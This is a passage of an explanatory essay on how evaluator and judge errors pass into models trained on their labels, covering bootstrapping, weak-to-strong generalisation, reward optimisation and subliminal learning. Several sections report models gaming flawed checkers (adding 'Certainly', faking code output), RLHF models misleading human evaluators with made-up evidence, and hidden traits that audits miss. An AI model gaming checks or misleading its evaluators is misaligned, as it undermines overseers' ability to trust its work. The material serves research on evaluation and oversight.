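### When an imitation beats the judge

The imitation in the table's last column is the main evidence that the part of a judgement the cues don't explain is mostly noise. Psychologists call this technique judgemental bootstrapping. Researchers fit a regression to a judge's past judgements, without any right answers, and use it to make new ones. The regression keeps the judge's weighting of the cues but removes the inconsistency caused by tiredness or distraction.

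A regression is perfectly predictable from the cues, so its achievement follows from setting Rₛ to 1 in the lens model equation. The second term disappears, leaving G × Rₑ. The imitation beats the judge when

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is what the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is what the judge gains from unmodelled knowledge.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. The imitations were more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of comparisons. The advantage was small, as the imitations had an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 and the psychologists 0.28. It largely remained when Goldberg built each imitation from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, with the imitation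 more accurate in 72% of comparisons. In a study by Robyn Dawes, a similar imitation of a graduate admissions committee had a correlation with students' later performance that was 0.06 higher than the committee's.

Judges beat their imitations in ten of the 39 results that Kaufmann and Wittmann list from medicine, business, education and psychology. In one of those ten, life insurance managers predicted which salespeople would succeed, and the correlation between their predictions and the outcome was 0.08 higher than the imitation's.

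A judge who loses to an imitation may still have unmodelled knowledge. In the worked example, the imitation's achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it beats even the judge with a C of 0.3, who reaches 0.684. The judge would win only if C exceeded 0.4. Replacing this judge with the imitation would improve accuracy but lose the judge's unmodelled knowledge.

Averaging judgements can reduce the noise in the remainder while keeping the knowledge. When Goldberg averaged the 29 psychologists' judgements, C rose from 0.08 to 0.13, and the average judgement did slightly better than its imitation (0.35 against 0.33). Researchers can do the same with repeated verdicts from a single LLM judge on the same item. If half the variance of the judge's remainder is noise and C is 0.3 for single verdicts, averaging many verdicts would raise C towards 0.3/√0.5, or about 0.42.

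Some evaluators, including most of the typed decision models, have almost no noise to remove. An imitation that beat one of these would probably have done so by leaving out unlisted biases or reactions to trivial wording.

### Comparing cases that look the same

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) argues that comparing accuracy is the wrong way to look for expertise. In its example, an outcome depends on two quantities. An algorithm uses the exact value of the first but has no access to the second, while an expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. The expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still know something about the second quantity that no algorithm could learn from the first.

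Their test assumes, as the hypothesis to reject, that the expert's judgement says nothing more about the outcome once the recorded features are known. It has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. In each pair, swap the expert's two judgements with a probability of one half.
3. Repeat this to create many swapped datasets, and count the expert's errors in each.
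4. Calculate how often a swapped dataset has fewer errors than the real one, counting ties as half on average. This share is approximately the p-value.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the features, it doesn't matter which of two cases with the same features received which judgement, so swapping the judgements shouldn't tend to increase the errors.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, would return after being discharged, or would die within 30 days.

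| | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Share of high-risk patients admitted | Share of other patients discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was more accurate than the physicians and missed hardly any more of the high-risk patients. Yet the physicians passed the test easily. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, only one patient turned out to be high-risk and the physicians had admitted only one. They had admitted the high-risk patient in 42 of those 44 pairs. If they had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the probability of a result this lopsided would have been less than one in a billion.

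The patients in each pair had the same values for the nine facts, so a clever combination of those facts can't explain the result, though it might explain a positive C. The physicians must have used something else, perhaps whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

The test shows that the knowledge exists but doesn't measure how useful it is. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, mainly because the physicians admitted almost everyone. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores any effect of the decision on the outcome. Some admitted patients may have had urgent treatment partly because they were already in hospital, which would make the decision to admit them look better than it was.

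### Applying the test to evaluators of language models

For an evaluator that compares responses, a matched pair is two comparisons with the same listed features. For example, in both comparisons the first response might be 100 words longer than the second and equally confident in tone. A pair is informative when the right response comes first in one comparison and second in the other, and the evaluator chose the first response once and the second once. The evaluator is then right both times or wrong both times.

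Most evaluators would pass if X contained only documented biases, because they can read the responses and X doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Passing would show only that the evaluator is doing its job. A harder test adds the best available automatic prediction of the right answer to X. Alur and colleagues point out that X can even be that prediction alone. The test then shows whether the evaluator's judgments contain any information about the right answer that the automatic prediction lacks.

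A single test over all items can also hide a bias. If researchers match comparisons on length alone, the invented evaluator of decimals is right in 86% of the informative pairs, which seems to show that it knows a lot about the right answer. If they test the two kinds of number separately, it is right in 95% of the informative pairs with ordinary numbers but only 30% of those with version-like numbers. Because the evaluator is wrong in most of the informative pairs with version-like numbers, its predictable errors there are a bias.

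To classify a pattern found by other means, researchers can run the test on only the items where the pattern occurs. They have to define that group without using the reference label or the verdict, because a group chosen for its errors would fail the test automatically.

Exact matches become rare as the list of features grows, so Alur and colleagues recommend more sophisticated tests for long lists. They also suggest fitting two models that predict the right answer, one from the features alone and the other from the features and the verdict, and comparing them on held-out items. If the loss is measured in bits, the reduction in loss from adding the verdict is an estimate of I(Y;V|X), the evaluator's unmodelled knowledge. Both models have to be flexible, as they do when predicting errors.

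### Bail judges and private information

A judge deciding on bail sees the defendant in court and may learn things that are not in the file, which is an algorithm's only input. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied whether judges could be using such private information to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released.

Researchers observe crimes only by defendants whom judges released. If judges can spot dangerous people in court and jail them, the released defendants will be safer than jailed defendants with similar files. An algorithm trained on released defendants would then underestimate the danger of releasing the jailed ones.

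Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose some of them to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so their outcomes were known. In one simulation of a policy based on the algorithm, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. As in Goldberg's study, an algorithm that merely imitated the judges also did better than the judges. The researchers concluded that the unrecorded information that led judges to depart from the algorithm's predictions acted more as noise than as a useful signal.

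This result is compatible with the emergency room result. The bail study tested whether judges' departures from a prediction help on balance, while the medical study tested whether physicians' decisions contain any extra information. In the worked example, a judge with a C of 0.3 passes only the second test.

According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of bail judges in New York City make systematic mistakes, not just random ones, when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

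### The surprisingly popular answer

Wrong answers can help researchers find the right answer if they know how the errors arise. For example, an evaluator that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right once its labels are reversed. A similar idea works for popular misconceptions.

Most people who don't know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania guess Philadelphia, because it is large and famous. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

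They explain this by comparing the question with one that the majority gets right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. They use invented probabilities for both questions. In their explanation, everyone knows how likely a "yes" vote would be if the true answer were yes and if it were no, but not which answer is true.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
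| Probability of yes before voting | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Each voter treats their own opinion as evidence. By Bayes' theorem, someone who votes yes on Philadelphia is two-thirds sure of it, so they expect a yes share of 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67%, or 86%. Every prediction lies between the share expected if the answer is yes and the share expected if it is no. The actual share is at the end of this range that corresponds to the correct answer.

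Votes and confidence can't distinguish the two questions, because on both, 67% of people vote yes and are two-thirds sure, while the others vote no and are five-sixths sure. The predictions add the information needed to distinguish them, by showing how strongly the misconception attracts votes even when it is false.

On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, so the rule rarely overturned the majority. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so even when a work was worth $100,000, the majority of a panel priced it above $30,000 only 10% of the time. The rule in effect accounted for this shared assumption by lowering the share of votes needed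 for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

An evaluator's preference for familiar answers is a similar problem, because some members of a panel may know both the right answer and the common mistake. But the rule can't help if nobody on the panel has the relevant knowledge, and repeated votes from one LLM judge don't supply it.

The method also depends on good predictions. If people predicted that only 60% would answer yes to the Philadelphia question, the actual 67% would make the wrong answer surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find the task too hard may predict an even split, which moves the result towards a majority vote.

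### When irrational choices reveal more

Errors can also reveal what people want, as with the over-optimistic person who risks the dangerous hole. *Human irrationality* measures this effect as the mutual information between a person's behaviour and their goals.

In one simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and an observer tried to work out which of four equally likely sets of goals the driver had. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and needed 2 bits of information to identify the goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the goals, which revealed only 0.006 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, which revealed 1 bit.

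Random errors can be informative too. An evaluator who always picks the better of two responses reveals which one is better but not by how much. If the evaluator's errors follow the usual logistic model, picking the better response 73% of the time implies a difference of 1 point, and picking it 95% of the time implies 3 points. The paper proves that in some cases this kind of inconsistency reveals a person's goals completely while perfect rationality reveals nothing, provided the observer knows the exact choice probabilities.

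The benefit depends on having the right model of the errors. In another simulation, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumes that the person's errors are random concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same. Across a set of random environments, assuming random errors often led to worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

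An imperfect model of the bias can still help. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed random errors, and so did observers who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. But the people they observed were simulated, and the list of possible goals was short and included the true ones. For a real evaluator, researchers would need to establish the type of bias separately, since behaviour alone can't reveal it.

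## What a model trained on the labels learns from their errors

A model trained on an evaluator's labels, called the student, may copy the evaluator's errors or average them out. The outcome depends more on whether the student can predict the errors than on how many there are.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a student trains on a very large number of labels from the invented evaluator of decimals, which is wrong on 30% of pairs. The student learns to give the most common label for each kind of pair. If the errors were random, the most common label would always be the right one, and the student would make no mistakes.

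But this evaluator errs on 70% of the pairs in which the numbers look like software versions and the wrong response is longer, so the student gets all of those wrong. When the numbers look like versions and the right response is longer, the labels split evenly and the student has to guess. Its overall error rate is about 19%, which is lower than the evaluator's, but all its mistakes are on version-like pairs.

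Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where a model writes responses and an evaluator accepts or rejects them. If the evaluator's errors depend only on whether the response is right, the average reward is the evaluator's true positive rate for right responses and its false positive rate for wrong ones. J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that when a judge's errors depend only on whether a response is right, they multiply the learning signal by J, the rate at which the judge accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A judge that accepts 90% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so the signal is half as strong but points in the same direction. When an error depends on another property of the response, such as a keyword, a model trained on the labels can learn to trigger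 or avoid the error.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its accuracy. Their measure is

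performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

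The students also shared many of their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the items in a two-option task and the student agrees with it on 80%, they can both be right on at most 70%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

The student might have made some of those mistakes anyway, but the way its accuracy changed during training suggests that it copied the supervisor. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

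Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this reward raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward didn't help on every task.

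### The same number of errors in different places

Burns and colleagues made errors artificially to see which ones a student copies. They used a language model to turn each question in a science dataset into a long list of numbers, and trained simple linear classifiers on these lists.

In one version, the supervisor used only the first part of each list and the student used all of it, so the student could imitate the supervisor perfectly, but it barely improved on the supervisor. In another, the student trained on correct labels with enough of them flipped at random to make them exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor's. This student was far more accurate than its labels.

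The third version combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of an imitable supervisor's labels. This made the labels less accurate than the supervisor's own, so the comparison was not at equal accuracy. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the noise and kept the learnable errors. This result is probably the best guide to what happens with a real evaluator, whose errors are a mixture of both kinds.

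On the language tasks, they also flipped the same number of labels on different sets of items, such as random items, those with the longest prompts, or those where the ceiling model was least confident. The students' accuracy varied widely depending on which labels were flipped, and they learned the errors on the longest prompts especially fast. When the researchers made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by writing it into each prompt, the students recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20%.

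Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than their student models were at imitating small models. If so, their results overstate how well training on human labels would work.

### Students that gain from what the evaluator knows

Students may beat their supervisors because the labels only prompt them to use what they already know. Goel and colleagues found signs that supervisors also add new knowledge. They trained 12 student–supervisor pairs on 15 of the same language tasks, and used CAPA to measure how much the two models' mistakes overlapped before training. Students gained more when the mistakes overlapped less, with a correlation of −0.85. The fairer figure is −0.35, which controls for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

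Goel and colleagues also looked at test items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of the same model rarely fail on exactly the same items. On items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and made the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%.

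Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher in three ways, at least in simple models such as linear regression:

- The teacher has fitted the noise in its own training data too closely, and the student smooths it out because its training penalises large weights. If the teacher's own penalty was already at or above the best value, the student gains nothing this way.
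- Earlier training has given the student a better sense of which patterns matter for the task. It can then beat even a perfectly tuned teacher.
- The teacher knows something easy but specific to the task, and the student already has a hard, general skill. In their example, a student learns a new language's vocabulary and grammar from the teacher and keeps its own ability to reason. Too much training on the teacher's labels could make it forget that skill.

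None of these mechanisms would necessarily remove an error that the student can easily represent. For example, a student that already represents how software versions work would easily learn the decimal evaluator's habit.

### How optimisation magnifies a small error

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the usual objective is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the KL divergence). The model that maximises this objective gives each response the probability

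new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives b extra points to responses that have some feature but are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(b/β). If 1% of the original model's responses have the feature and b/β is 5, the odds rise 148-fold and the share rises to 60%. In an audit of the original model's responses, only about 1% would have the feature, so the mistake would barely affect the measured error rate.

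Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different errors affect this kind of training. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker they had deliberately corrupted.

| Error in the checker | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
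| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Wrongly rejecting a format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting near misses did more harm because, after about 50 steps, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, leaving almost nothing to learn from. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start, but with "python" they wrote what looked like code and made up its output.

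The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. In one comparison, accuracy only leveled off with a checker that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one, but it collapsed with a lopsided checker that accepted fewer wrong answers.

A model could trigger these simple errors on any question, but natural errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models that learned to program with incomplete tests, which sometimes accepted wrong code. In one family of models, 2,821 accepted programs failed stricter tests, and an audit of all of them found that about half were actually wrong. But the rate of such cases reached its long-run level within the first few training steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong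 program, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching new ones. An audit of the tests before training also predicted fairly well which tasks would have the most false acceptances (a rank correlation of 0.80).

A likely reason for the difference is that each gap in the tests lets through particular wrong programs for one problem, so no single habit earns a false reward everywhere the way writing "Certainly" does.

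### Do people make more mistakes after training?

If the trained model exploits weaknesses that the reward model learned from people, people should find its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge the model's work from before and after training, allowing three minutes for an answer about a long passage and ten minutes for a program.

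| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

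This evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training code. According to their full critique, the code cut off part of the input, so the model could only learn to be persuasive, not correct. They reran the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer language model and a few minor changes, and the exploitation disappeared. When they also fixed the main bugs, the result reversed, and training greatly improved the model's true accuracy. They didn't rerun the other two experiments, but about 35% of the programming prompts had also been cut off.

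The rise in human error may therefore be due more to a broken set-up than to the usual effect of training on human preferences. It may still accurately show what happens when a model can't see enough to solve the task.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. But these increases measure the model's language, so they don't show that evaluators made more mistakes.

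### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up something from its teacher that has no visible connection to the training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train a copy of the original model on the rest. The student never sees the word "owl", but afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

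Their explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Mδ, where M describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηMᵀMδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

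δ · ηMᵀMδ = η |Mδ|² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, the argument no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference without sharing the teacher's starting point, but the effect is much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did. Among these, the probability of naming it rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, the share was 19% and the median rise was 0.8 points.

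The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

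Low-rank adapters, which restrict training to changing a model's weights in only a few directions, strengthen transfer but are not necessary for it. Nief and colleagues attributed transfer to these adapters, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Tang and colleagues both found it without them. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after ordinary training and 87% of the time with the most restrictive adapter. More varied data and penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect. Restricting training is a natural way to stop a student from fitting its supervisor's mistakes, so developers who do this may also strengthen transfer.

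### Hidden traits in labels

In these experiments, the teacher wrote the training data. An evaluator only chooses between responses or scores them, so it can pass much less on to the model trained on its labels.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge's choices alone can pass a preference on to a model trained on them. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and another copy of the model acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much the judge's probability for each sequence rose when they told the judge that it loved cats. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Training a student model on these labels raised its preference for cats, and training on the reversed labels lowered that preference. The results were weaker for pandas.

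Subtracting the neutral judge's likelihood isolates the trait, but real labels don't include this subtraction. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's full scores instead, and tested 48 combinations of student, animals, type of text and way of giving the judge its preference. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of them. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several cases the animals that students named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. When they used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these traits showed up in the students' answers.

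An audit of readable features would probably miss this, because it checks for preferences about things people can see in a response, and lists of numbers show nothing about animals. Kim and Choi found that judges who loved different animals favoured slightly larger or smaller numbers. An auditor could measure this tilt but would have no reason to connect it with an animal. There may also be no error to find, because neither of two random sequences is the right answer.

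This explanation doesn't apply to human labels, because a human evaluator doesn't share starting weights with the student. It applies only weakly to judges from other model families. Some preferences pass between families through ordinary text, even after filtering, but Feng and colleagues note that people and LLM judges can often spot traces of them in that text.

### An experiment that isolates the residual errors

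To find out whether a student learns an evaluator's residual errors, researchers can train copies of one model on different versions of the same labels:

1. The evaluator's original labels.
2. The labels after correction for the known biases. The correction has to change individual labels, not just their average.
3. Correct labels with errors added at random, as many as the corrected labels contain.

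Comparing the second and third students shows the effect of the learnable errors that the correction left behind. If the corrected labels contain noticeably fewer errors than the original labels, the original labels also need their own random version.

For the decimal evaluator, with length as the only known bias, an ideal student that learns the most common label for each kind of pair would do as follows:

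| Training labels | Wrong labels | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 19% |
| Corrected for length | 29% | 25% |
| Same number of errors, placed at random | 29% | 0% |

Correcting the length bias makes the labels slightly better but the student worse. The bias had been preventing some of the evaluator's errors on version-like pairs. Without it, the evaluator errs on about 60% of all such pairs, so the student learns the wrong answer for every one of them.

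A real student will differ from this ideal one. If the student is a reward model, a length bias can remain in its scores without changing any of its choices, and later optimisation can exploit that bias. Researchers should therefore also train a language model against each student and check the results with reference labels.

Random errors also fall on easy items, where a capable student can learn to answer correctly despite them. A stricter version would move errors only among items of similar difficulty that have the same listed features. The labels would then keep the documented biases and the same number of errors on hard items, and lose only the residual pattern.

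The training runs should start from the same weights and use the same prompts in the same order, and researchers should repeat them with several random seeds. In Kim and Choi's experiments, changes unrelated to the judge's trait varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait's effect, so unpaired runs could easily have hidden that effect.

If the second and third students do equally well on new prompts, a student of this size didn't learn a harmful residual pattern from this amount of data. A larger student, or one trained on more labels, might still learn one. If the second student does worse than the third, researchers can check whether it makes mistakes on the same kinds of items as the evaluator.

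To test whether the student also learned something true, researchers can train a fourth copy on correct labels and look at the items it gets wrong but the evaluator gets right. If it did, the second student should do better on these items than another copy trained on correct labels with a different random seed. When the evaluator is an LLM judge from the student's own family, researchers should repeat the experiment with a judge from another family and test the students on subjects the labels didn't cover.
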